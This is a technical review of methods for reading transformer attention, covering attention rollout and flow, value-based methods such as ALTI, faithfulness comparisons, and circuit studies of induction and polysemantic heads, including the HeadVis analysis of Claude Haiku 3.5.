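Wen and colleagues claim that the set of solutions grows with model size, which is sound as a claim about which solutions exist. Extra heads can output zero and extra layers can leave the residual stream unchanged, so a larger model can do anything a smaller one can, and more. Wen and colleagues also proved that pruning a much larger random transformer in two ways can produce close imitations of two quite different models, and that these imitations can share any one weight matrix you choose.

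It is a separate question whether larger models learn a wider variety of maps in training. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to output only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference between maps fell from over 2 to 0.24. This suggests that restricting one layer's output reduces variety in the next layer's maps, but the experiment compares restricted with unrestricted models, not small with large ones. Predicting ordinary text is also much more demanding than matching brackets, which may rule out many maps. Some maps recur in models with different training, such as those of previous-token heads and their counterparts in image transformers.

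## Can the maps of all layers be combined into one readable map?

Researchers can combine the attention maps of all layers into one estimate of how much each input token contributed. In a small six-layer model, the combined map identified the important words far better than the last layer's map. But with the simplest method, attention rollout, the rows of the combined map can become nearly identical as depth increases, largely because of the formula rollout uses. Methods that also use value vectors or gradients do better, but few have been tested for faithfulness on a model with more than 12 layers.

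The combination is meant to correct for the mixing of tokens in earlier layers, which a late layer's map alone doesn't show.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input. The first, attention rollout, has three steps:

1. In each layer, average the maps of all heads.
2. Take half of this average and add half of the identity, the map in which every token attends only to itself. The identity stands for the residual stream, which carries each token's vector forward.
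3. Multiply the resulting maps through the layers.

With A for a layer's average map and I for the identity, this is

R = Â_L ⋯ Â₂ Â₁, where Â = ½A + ½I

Suppose a two-layer model reads "Cats chase birds". In layer 1, "chase" attends only to "Cats", and each of the other two tokens attends only to itself. In layer 2, "birds" attends only to "chase", and each of the other two attends only to itself. The layer 2 map gives "Cats" no weight in the row for "birds", although the vector at "chase" already contains information from "Cats".

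Rollout recovers this link. After step 2, the row for "birds" in layer 2 has a weight of 0.5 on "chase" and 0.5 on "birds", and the row for "chase" in layer 1 has 0.5 on "Cats" and 0.5 on "chase". The path from "birds" through "chase" to "Cats" has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When several paths lead to the same input token, rollout adds their weights.

Attention flow uses the same adjusted maps but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. For every input token, it finds the largest possible flow from the given position to that token. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so "Cats" gets 0.5 instead of 0.25.

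| Row for "birds" | Cats | chase | birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 map alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Flow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The flow values don't sum to 1 because the method computes each one separately. In this example they don't distinguish the three tokens at all. Abnar and Zuidema saw a milder version of this in real sentences, where flow spread its weight over a set of important tokens and rollout was more focused. Flow is also much slower. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

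Both methods leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, and assume that attention and the residual stream contribute equally in every layer. Averaging the heads also discards their differences, although Abnar and Zuidema describe a way to analyse heads separately.

### A test on a six-layer model

Abnar and Zuidema trained an encoder with six layers of eight heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key", not the nearer noun "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time. It made its prediction from the final vector of a class token, so the row for that token is the relevant one.

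In the plotted examples, the raw maps were almost uniform above layer 3. These maps are averages over eight heads, though, so individual heads may have been sharper.

Abnar and Zuidema measured how much the model relied on each word by replacing the words one at a time with a marker for unknown words and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They computed the rank correlation between these changes and the class token's attention weights in 2,000 sentences.

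| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow are far better guides than the raw map. But the raw map of layer 1 scores 0.69, almost as high as either of them. For this task, a reader could have ignored the other five layers, but would have needed the replacement test to know that.

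The correlations also depend heavily on where the class token ranks. In layer 1, rollout differs from the raw map only by the added identity matrix, which raises the class token's weight on itself and leaves the order of all the other tokens unchanged. Yet the correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.32. Part of the difference between the methods in later layers could therefore come from the class token's rank.

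The advantage nearly disappeared on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Abnar and Zuidema took a copy trained to classify sentences as positive or negative and compared its attention with gradients in 100 sentences. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.09 for the raw map, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The same comparison in their own model gave 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61, so the change of measure explains little of the drop. Depth doesn't explain it either, because both models have six layers. The task, training and model size also differed.

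They also tried BERT on two sentences with a hidden pronoun, such as "The author talked to Sara about ___ book", where the missing word could be "his" or "her". Flow matched the model's prediction in both sentences, but rollout matched it in only one.

### What happens to rollout as layers are added

In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. They trained three models at each depth, all with a width of 64 and four heads per layer. The models explained between 68.6% and 69.8% of the variance in age, with no trend as depth increased.

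The rollouts changed enormously. Biccari and colleagues measured how far their rows still differed with the Dobrushin coefficient:

κ = ½ · max Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|, where the maximum is over all pairs of rows i and k

This coefficient is the share of weight that would have to move to turn one of the two most different rows into the other. It is 1 if those rows give weight to no tokens in common and 0 if all rows are identical. In the two-layer example, the rollout rows that differ most are 1, 0, 0 for "Cats" and 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 for "birds", so the coefficient is 0.75.

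In the age models, it fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20. At 20 layers, the rollout has practically the same row for every token.

Biccari and colleagues derive an upper bound on the coefficient that contains the factor 2^−L, where L is the number of layers. They don't work out the simplest case, in which the coefficient is exactly 2^−L. Suppose that in each layer's average map, every token has the same row of weights. After step 2 of rollout, rows i and k share the half that comes from the map. They differ only in the other half, which goes to token i in one row and to token k in the other. Write eᵢ for a row with all its weight on token i. Then

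(eᵢ − eₖ) Â = ½ (eᵢ − eₖ)

because the shared row cancels. Each layer halves the difference again, so after L layers the two rows differ by 2^−L (eᵢ − eₖ), which gives a coefficient of 2^−L. The result is the same whichever row the tokens share, and even if that row changes from layer to layer or from person to person.

| Layers | Measured coefficient | 2^−L | Measured / 2^−L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 1.4 |
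| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 1.6 |

The measured values are never more than twice those of maps with identical rows. From 3 to 20 layers, the measured coefficient was multiplied by 0.504 per layer on average, compared with exactly 0.5 for identical rows. The coefficient therefore declines about as fast as it would under the half-identity rule if the maps contained no information about which token attends to which. The speed of this decline is not evidence that deeper models mix their tokens more thoroughly.

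The rule alone doesn't force the decline. If every token attended only to itself, the coefficient would stay at 1 at any depth. The figures also don't prove that each layer's map had identical rows, since differences between rows can also cancel out from one layer to the next. Biccari and colleagues averaged the rollouts of everyone in the test set before computing the coefficient, which can hide differences too. They didn't report coefficients for untrained models, so it is unclear whether training speeds up or slows the decline.

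The contraction of the rollout is also separate from rank collapse, in which the token vectors themselves converge. The steady accuracy can't show whether the vectors stayed distinct, because these models average all their final vectors before predicting an age.

A rollout with identical rows can't show which input contributed to which position, but it can still rank the inputs overall. In the trained models, making the shared row even would mean moving 7% to 8% of its weight, compared with about 1% in untrained models. The row therefore reflects something about training, but perhaps not what the prediction depends on. Across all 72 measurements, its ranking had almost no correlation with a gradient-based estimate of importance. The top six measurements in each ranking overlapped more, with three to five in common on average, depending on depth. Two random lists of six would share half a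 measurement on average.

### Rollout on language models

In language models, attention sinks and the causal mask make rollouts even less informative. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, computed rollouts for different texts in several models, including the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B. The maps looked much the same whatever the text, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens, such as Llama's start marker.

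The causal mask would bias rollout toward the first token even in a model without sinks. If three tokens in a decoder always spread their attention evenly over themselves and the tokens before them, rollout puts 94% of the third token's weight on the first after 12 layers. The first token can attend only to itself, so weight that reaches it never leaves. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and suggested correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

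Liang and colleagues split the rollout by the number of attention steps on a path. At each layer, a path either goes through attention or stays in the residual stream, so N layers give 2^N combinations:

(A_N + I) ⋯ (A₁ + I) = I + (terms with one map) + (terms with two maps) + … + A_N ⋯ A₁

They found that sinks were weakest in the terms with one map and grew stronger in the terms with more. Every term has the same weight, so the share of terms with k maps is the number of ways to choose k layers out of N, divided by 2^N. As layers are added, the terms with few maps soon make up a negligible share of the total, which helps explain why rollout works worse in deeper models.

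| Layers | Share of rollout from paths with at most three attention steps |
|---|---|
| 6 | 66% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 28 | 0.001% |

In Dong and colleagues' toy models, short paths made far better predictions than long ones. If that holds for large language models, a 28-layer rollout gives almost no weight to the most useful paths.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the separate terms are more informative than the whole by training an image classifier to recognise which text a map came from. They trained it on maps from Llama and Gemma models and tested it on maps from Qwen2-1.5B. It identified the correct text for 27.9% of rollouts, compared with 52.6% of the maps for one attention step, 67.1% for two and 76.5% for three. Low-order maps therefore differ more clearly between texts and are more alike between models than rollouts are. Accuracy rises from one step to three even though sinks grow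 stronger, so sinks can't be the only thing that affects it. The test doesn't show whether any of these maps reflect what the models used to make predictions.

### Adding the value vectors

A head that puts most of its weight on a sink may copy almost nothing from it, but rollout counts that weight in full. One repair is to replace each attention weight with the size of what the head actually copies. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, describe how Kobayashi and colleagues did this in 2020 and 2021. They split the output of a layer's attention block at position i into one vector for each token j:

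Tᵢ(xⱼ) = the sum over heads of (attention weight × value and output matrices × xⱼ), rescaled by layer normalisation

When j = i, the token's own residual-stream vector is added before the rescaling. The contribution of token j is the length of Tᵢ(xⱼ). In the earlier example, where a head gives 90% of its weight to a start marker but copies more from "Cats", the marker's share falls to 31%.

This method also combines heads more meaningfully than averaging their maps does. If two heads copy opposite vectors from the same token, their contributions cancel, as they do in the model, whereas an average of the maps would show strong attention to that token.

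The residual stream's weight also reflects its actual size instead of being fixed at one half. According to Ferrando and colleagues, earlier studies found that attention has a fairly small effect in BERT compared with the residual stream. After 12 layers, the part of a token's weight that never leaves its own position is 0.02% with a fixed half, but would be 7% if attention contributed 20% in each layer. The second figure is closer to the 10.7% median contribution that Brunner and colleagues measured with gradients for a token's own input in BERT's last layer, although the two measures aren't the same.

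Ferrando and colleagues saw two problems with using length. Token vectors in these models tend to point in similar directions, so length alone misses how the contributions relate to one another. A few entries of the vectors are also extremely large and dominate any length computed from squares. Their own method, ALTI, instead measures how close each contribution is to the block's output yᵢ:

contribution of j ∝ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁)

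Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI scales the contributions in each row to sum to 1, then multiplies the resulting maps through the layers as rollout does.

Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (1, 4) and (0, −4), which add up to an output of (4, 0). The second and third vectors are the longest, at 4.1 and 4, but they mostly cancel. ALTI gives all the credit to the first token because its vector is at a distance of 1 from the output, which is less than the output's size of 4, while the other two are at distances of 7 and 8.

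ALTI's answer here is debatable, because without the second token the output would be (3, −4) instead of (4, 0). Another method, value zeroing, measures this kind of effect directly by setting one token's value vector to zero, keeping the attention weights fixed, and recording how much the vectors at other positions change. If the change is measured by direction, value zeroing assigns importance to the second and third tokens in this example but none to the first, since removing the first leaves (1, 0), which points the same way as (4, 0). The two methods can give opposite answers because ALTI measures how closely a token's contribution resembles the output, while value zeroing measures how much the output changes when the token is removed.

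### How much the corrections help

Ferrando and colleagues tested each method by deleting the tokens it ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the model's prediction fell. They averaged the fall over several amounts of deletion, up to half the text. A larger fall means the method found tokens the model depended on. GlobEnc combines the length-based contributions with rollout and adds a later normalisation step. Integrated gradients, a common method that doesn't use attention maps, adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from a blank text to the real one.

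| Model and task | Rollout | Lengths | GlobEnc | ALTI | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment of short sentences | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.317 | 0.223 |
| BERT, sentiment of film reviews | 0.090 | 0.148 | 0.207 | 0.308 | 0.214 |
| BERT, singular or plural verb | 0.108 | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.372 | 0.315 |
| DistilBERT, sentiment of short sentences | 0.152 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 0.332 | 0.295 |

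Rollout scores lowest in every row, and ALTI scores highest. Both multiply maps through all the layers, so multiplication alone can't explain rollout's poor results. Much of the problem must be in the maps that rollout multiplies.

The two rows for short sentences also allow a rough comparison of depth, since DistilBERT has half as many layers as the standard BERT-base. Rollout scores twice as high on DistilBERT as on BERT, while ALTI scores almost the same on both. This fits the idea that depth harms rollout in particular. But the two models differ in their training, and integrated gradients improves on DistilBERT too, so depth may not fully explain rollout's higher score.

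Ferrando and colleagues also applied the methods to ten versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights. The tokens ALTI picked out varied less between versions than those picked out by the gradient methods. However, ALTI can't explain why a model gave one answer rather than another, because it only covers the model up to the final token vectors and leaves out the classifier that turns them into an answer.

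Feed-forward blocks are harder to include. They can't bring in information from other tokens, but they can amplify or erase what attention has brought to a position. The result often can't be divided among tokens in a unique way. Suppose two tokens contribute 2 and −1 to one entry, and the block replaces negative numbers with zero. Together they produce 1, but separately they would produce 2 and 0. Ferrando and colleagues extended ALTI to include the normalisation step after the feed-forward block, but not the block itself. They found that this made a negligible difference, which is little evidence about the effect of the block.

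### Tracing relevance back from the prediction

Rollout and ALTI give the same map whichever prediction is being explained. Relevance propagation starts from the model's score for one answer and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) combines this with the gradients of the attention weights, so that a weight counts for more if raising it would raise the score of the chosen answer. The method removes negative values, averages over the heads, and multiplies through the layers much as rollout does. A head with a strong sink should therefore have little influence on the map if its weights have little effect on the answer.

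Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) evaluated rollout in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, but they left out this method and concentrated on simpler ones. They trained image models to recognise defects on silicon wafers, including a vision transformer with 12 layers of three heads. They then set the pixels each method ranked highest to zero and tracked the probability of the model's prediction. The area under the resulting probability curve is low if the method ranks the important pixels highest.

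Rollout on the vision transformer scored 0.211. Grad-CAM, a gradient method for image models, scored 0.432 to 0.525 on three other networks. Both the model and the method differ, so these scores don't show that rollout is the better method. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and measures the effect on the output, scored 0.093 on the same vision transformer, compared with 0.221 for rollout in the same training run.

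Rollout's lead over Grad-CAM also depended on how Jia and colleagues removed the pixels. When they blurred them instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score rose to 0.693, within the other networks' range of 0.559 to 0.700. On a second set of images, which showed defects in manufactured objects, rollout overlapped best with the defects but had the worst deletion score of the four networks' usual methods. Its maps looked right to a person but did not identify the pixels that most affected the model's prediction.

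Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, tested rollout on Llama 3.1 8B, a much deeper model with 32 layers. The model answered 350 questions about short passages that contained the answers. They measured how well each method ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage. They also hid up to 20% of the passage from the model's attention, and compared hiding the highest-ranked tokens first with hiding the lowest-ranked first. In both columns, higher is better.

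| Method | Finding the answer | Effect of hiding tokens on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout is barely better than a random ranking at finding the answer, although it contains some information about which tokens matter. AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation adapted to transformers, does far better on both tests. AtMan weakens the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output. Its result in the first column may be too low, because Lan and colleagues scored each method at the step of the answer where it did best, and AtMan produces only one map for the whole answer. Rollout did poorly even though it could benefit from this way of scoring.

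Rollout, AtMan, AttnLRP and MACS have therefore all been tested for faithfulness at 32 layers. Ferrando and colleagues tested length-based maps, GlobEnc and ALTI on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, whose base versions have at most 12 layers. Liang and colleagues computed length-based and ALTI maps for deeper decoders, including Llama 3.1 8B, but only to see how similar the maps were across models. On Qwen2-1.5B, their classifier recognised the text from 18.5% of the length-based maps and 22.6% of the ALTI maps, slightly fewer than with rollout. Strong results on BERT may therefore not carry over to deep decoders. Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Lan and colleagues included value zeroing or the method of Chefer and colleagues in their comparisons.

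MACS, which Lan and colleagues designed, is much simpler than AttnLRP. In each layer, it takes the largest attention weight that any head gives an input token from the position where the model predicts the next token. It combines this weight with a constant so that a single low value can't erase the token, then multiplies the results over all layers. A token scores highly if some head attends to it strongly in layer after layer. Unlike rollout, MACS doesn't trace paths through other tokens, so it ignores how information mixes between tokens.

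When Lan and colleagues averaged the heads instead of taking the largest weight, the score for finding answers fell only from 0.601 to 0.570. Averaging over 32 heads in each layer therefore loses some information, but it can't be the main reason rollout scores 0.147 on the same model. The two methods differ more in how they combine layers. Following direct attention to each position worked much better for finding an answer in a passage than adding up every possible path, perhaps because most positions still carry enough information to identify their own token.

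## What do circuit studies find when they read single heads?

Circuit studies analyze a few heads individually instead of combining all the maps. They try to find out what each head attends to, what it copies and which other heads it relies on. In a model with a single attention layer, researchers can read most of this from the weights. From the second layer on, a head can respond to information that earlier heads have added to a token, so its map may show a clear link between two words but not the reason for it. This seems to make middle-layer heads in large language models harder to interpret than early ones, though the evidence comes from a few heads in one model.

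### One attention layer

Elhage and colleagues divide each head into two circuits. The QK circuit combines the query and key matrices and determines where the head attends. The OV circuit combines the value and output matrices and determines what the head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a given token.

They studied small decoders without feed-forward blocks. If such a model has only one attention layer, its heads read the original token vectors, and their output goes straight into the prediction. Leaving position aside, each circuit is then a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

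QK table = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV table = W_U W_O W_V W_E

W_E turns tokens into vectors, and W_U turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. The other matrices belong to the head. Each entry in the QK table is the attention score between two tokens. Each entry in the OV table shows how much attending to one token raises the score of another as the next token.

Suppose the QK table has a high entry for attending from "chase" to "Cats", and the OV table has a high entry for "Cats" and "mice". If "Cats" appears anywhere before "chase", the head makes "mice" more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues call this three-token pattern a skip-trigram. The model's prediction is the sum of contributions from its heads and from a direct path that predicts the next token from the current one alone.

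The tables don't fully determine what the model does, because the softmax makes the weight on each token, such as "Cats", depend on every other token in the text. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) uses a task that skip-trigrams can't solve. The model reads two names, then one of them again, and has to give the other. After "John Mary Mary", the answer is "John". All the models had a width of 8 and no feed-forward blocks.

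| Layers | Heads per layer | Head dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | About 50% probability for each of the two names |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Always correct |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | About as good as one layer with two heads |

The single head attends equally to the first two names and promotes both, so it can't favor one over the other. In the two-head model, one head does the same. The second head splits its attention between the repeated name and the first mention of the other name.

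Each head therefore attends about equally to both names, but their outputs differ. The first head's output is roughly the sum of the two name vectors, correct + incorrect, while the second's is closer to the difference, correct − incorrect. Their sum is roughly twice the correct name's vector. Attention weights are never negative, so only the OV circuit, not the attention map, shows that the second head subtracts one of the names it attends to. The second head's output also points partly in the same direction as the first's, so their roles are not fully separate.

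Splitting one head of dimension 8 into two of dimension 4 doesn't change the number of weights, so the two-head model's success isn't due to its size. But Adhikari included all 60 possible sequences in every training batch, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model could handle sequences it hadn't seen.

### Composition and induction heads

In a model with a second attention layer, a head can use the output of an earlier head, which is called composition. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds, depending on whether the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's queries, keys or values. Composition through queries or keys changes where the later head attends, while composition through values changes what it copies.

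Adhikari's two-layer model relies on composition. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second layer's queries removed almost all of the model's accuracy, while subtracting it from the values cut accuracy by 93% and from the keys by 27%. The abstract of a later version, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), names queries and keys as the main route instead. At the position where the model gives its answer, the second layer's map looks almost the same as the map of the second head in the one-layer model. But the head in the two-layer model is reading information that the first layer has already gathered, so two nearly identical maps can belong to different mechanisms.

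The best-known example of composition is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. For example, if a model reads "Cats chase small birds. Cats", an induction head helps it predict "chase" as the next word. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from "chase" to "Cats". It adds the information "the previous token was 'Cats'" to the residual stream at "chase".
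2. In layer 2, the second "Cats" produces a query that matches keys containing this information.
3. The key at "chase" matches, so the induction head attends from the second "Cats" to "chase".
4. The head's OV circuit copies "chase", which makes "chase" more likely as the next word.

The induction head's map has a bright cell in the row for the second "Cats" and the column for "chase", which correctly shows where the head gets its answer. The head would attend just as strongly to any other word in that place, because it responds to the information the layer 1 head wrote there. Someone who saw only this map might wrongly think that the head links animals to verbs. The layer 1 map shows a link from "chase" to "Cats", but neither map shows that the induction head depends on the layer 1 head.

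Singh and colleagues give an example of this dependence. They trained a decoder with two layers of eight heads each to label handwritten characters. The model is given two pictures, each followed by its label, and then another picture of one of the two characters. It can find the right label by matching the new picture to the earlier one of the same character and copying the label that follows, as an induction head would. It can also learn in training which label belongs to each character, and then copy that label from the input.

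The model first used the text and later switched to memory. Singh and colleagues detected the switch by swapping the two labels in some test sequences, which makes the two methods give opposite answers. On ordinary sequences, both methods lead from the last picture to the same label, so a layer 2 map doesn't show which one the model is using.

The change was in layer 1, where the heads at first attended from each label to the picture before it and later attended from each label to itself. The layer 2 heads barely changed. When the researchers put the final layer 2 weights into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved much as before, except for ones from the very start of training. The same layer 2 heads therefore carried out two strategies, depending on the input they received from layer 1.

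### Stacked heads in deeper models

Longer chains of reasoning require more layers. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied a task that extends induction to several steps. In "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", the model has to get from c to b, from b to a and from a to 3, which makes three steps. For D steps, a transformer needs at least this many layers:

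layers ≥ log₃(2D)

The proof assumes that a position can attend to another only if they already share some information, and that it then receives everything stored there. Each position therefore holds an unbroken stretch of the chain. In each layer, a position can at most triple its stretch by joining it to one of the same length on each side. Three steps need at least two layers, and 40 steps need at least four. Real models may need more. The formula gives one layer for a single step, which is ordinary induction, but induction heads need two.

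Muşat also trained models with 1 to 8 layers, keeping the width at 128 and the number of heads at eight per layer. The later steps of a chain were harder to learn and required more layers. The models learned the task only if they had to output every intermediate result as well as the final one. This experiment shows that deeper models are more capable, but it measured errors, not how readable the attention maps were.

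To study attention maps, Muşat trained three 12-layer models with one head per layer on chains of three steps. In each model, only four of the 12 heads did anything useful, and a person could recognise their patterns by eye. The first useful head always linked each token to the one before it, as in an induction circuit. The rest of the circuit differed considerably between the models, although they had the same architecture and task.

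Muşat then tested these readings by replacing the maps. The replacements for the idle heads were uniform maps or maps in which each token attends only to itself, and those for the useful heads put all the weight on the expected token. With these replacements, the squared error rose from below 0.01 but stayed below 0.05. Removing any one useful link raised it to between 0.17 and 0.89, except for links in the first useful head, where it stayed at or below 0.1. These maps are therefore readable in all three senses, because a person can see the pattern, state the job and predict what happens when the map changes.

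A 24-layer model trained on four-step chains had a more complicated circuit, with several paths between the same positions, but it was still possible to work out by hand. An induction circuit in layers 14 and 21 developed first, followed by heads in layers 22, 23 and 24 that built on it.

These maps stayed readable despite the models' depth. But each layer had only one head, the models learned a single task, and most of their layers did nothing. A language model has to use its heads for many tasks at once, so its circuits are probably harder to separate.

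### HeadVis: four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, using a tool built by researchers at the company. The tool collects a head's attention patterns from a wide range of texts, because a head that seems to do one thing on a narrow set of prompts often behaves differently on other text.

HeadVis also breaks down the attention score between two tokens into a sum over pairs of features, one from the attending token and one from the token it attends to. The features are 10 million patterns in the residual stream that a separate network has learned to detect, and many of them stand for something a person can name. HeadVis breaks down what the head copies in the same way. Both breakdowns are reliable only if the features are good.

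**Induction.** Haiku has induction heads throughout its layers. Those in the early layers often copy literally, as in the example with "Cats", while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One such head attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream", though "gleam" hasn't appeared before. It does so because the query at "gleam" contains a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the key at the line break contains one for following an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would, and only its QK circuit is looser. Other heads match translations, opposites, family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle", or items in the same place on two lists.

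The usual test for induction heads looks for repeated tokens, so it misses those that match more loosely. Such a head can have a sharp attention map and still seem to attend to unrelated words until someone finds what the words have in common.

**An early head with three jobs.** An earlier study had found that one head helps the model keep track of the length of a line. It attends from each line break to the one before. On a broader range of texts, Luger and colleagues found two more jobs:

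- It links the two parts of a year. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- It links the parts of a long word, such as "ability" and "interpret" in "interpretability".

Luger and colleagues then plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which these vary most. The three jobs formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated jobs. A stricter test would be to build three heads with one job each and show that together they reproduce the original, but nobody has run that test on this head yet.

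The head's attention maps are easy to read, but they don't show the exact rule it follows. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed text, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the maps nor the features had suggested this limit.

One head was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question, and its attention maps gave only a vague idea of what it does. Luger and colleagues write that this is typical of heads in the middle layers, where patterns between tokens are "less readable than in early-layer heads".

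The plots that had separated the early head's three jobs showed a single cloud for this head, but the features were more helpful. In multiple-choice questions, a sentiment task and dialogue, the head seems to attend to content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. The features for "relevant" differ in each case and point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together.

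Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one general job, but they aren't convinced, because they have looked at only a few examples and can't describe the job precisely enough to test it on new texts. The explanation thus starts with the attention map, but most of it comes from outside the map.

**Another head in the middle layers suppresses members of the same set.** It attends mainly between names of places, people and teams. For example, it attends from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than "Modrić", although Modrić was the one who played for Real Madrid. To test whether the head avoids things that belong together, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all of them were in one country, when only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. If it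 treated all five cities alike, this would happen in about 20%.

The QK circuit explains the result because the head's matrices reverse the relation between a country and its own cities. In the residual stream, their cosine similarity was 0.17. With the average subtracted, the country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities.

On ordinary texts, the pattern was much less clear. In one, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a phrase about having a real laugh. The two words alone don't explain this, but the text is about a trip to Zambia and mentions Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". The later head responded to those features, which is composition through keys.

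The researchers checked this by changing the country. The weight on "a" was 0.87 with "Ivory Coast", 0.08 with "Zambia" and 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. This is good evidence that the Zambian features matter. However, 0.27 is still far below 0.87, so being a different country from Zambia doesn't fully explain the attention from "Ivory".

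The case shows how depth can make a sharp map hard to read. But Luger and colleagues compared layers within one model, and they presented case studies rather than counting the readable heads in each layer. They also chose the early head because its functions were easy to separate, which may exaggerate the contrast with the middle layers.

### Jobs that don't match heads

A polysemantic head does several jobs. One job may also be spread over several heads, so no single head's map shows all of it. According to the attention superposition hypothesis, both happen because a model has more attention jobs than heads.

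Polysemantic heads alone are weak evidence that heads share jobs. Luger and colleagues point out that a head writes a vector with many dimensions, so it can put the results of unrelated jobs in different directions, and later layers can tell them apart. A single neuron in a feed-forward block can't do this, because it writes in only one direction. The early head with three jobs could therefore do all three without sharing any of them with other heads.

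He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for functions shared across heads by replacing the attention in each layer with many more, simpler heads, called attention units. They trained the units to reproduce the original layer's output. Each unit's output lies along a single direction, and only the most active units contribute at each token.

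| Model | Original heads per layer | Units per layer | Active units per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

Many of these units have narrow functions that a person can describe. One in Pythia is an induction head only for the word "you". In Llama, six units together identify the numbers in "36 + 62 =". Three of them respond to the first number. One responds to numbers between 27 and 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

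The units for "you" and the like can then be traced back to the original heads. In the main text, He and colleagues report that about 25% of the units in Pythia are spread over several heads. The appendix gives a higher figure, based on how many heads are needed to account for 90% of a unit. About half the units need only one head, a quarter need two and a quarter need three or more. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It reports no clear trend across layers, so jobs don't seem to be spread more widely in deeper layers, at least in this 12-layer model.

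They also took samples of 100 units from Pythia's layers and had a language model describe each unit, then predict its activity from the description. The predictions scored lower in deeper layers. This fits Luger and colleagues' impression that later heads are harder to read, but He and colleagues note that the scores may have dropped because the language model is poor at following links between distant tokens.

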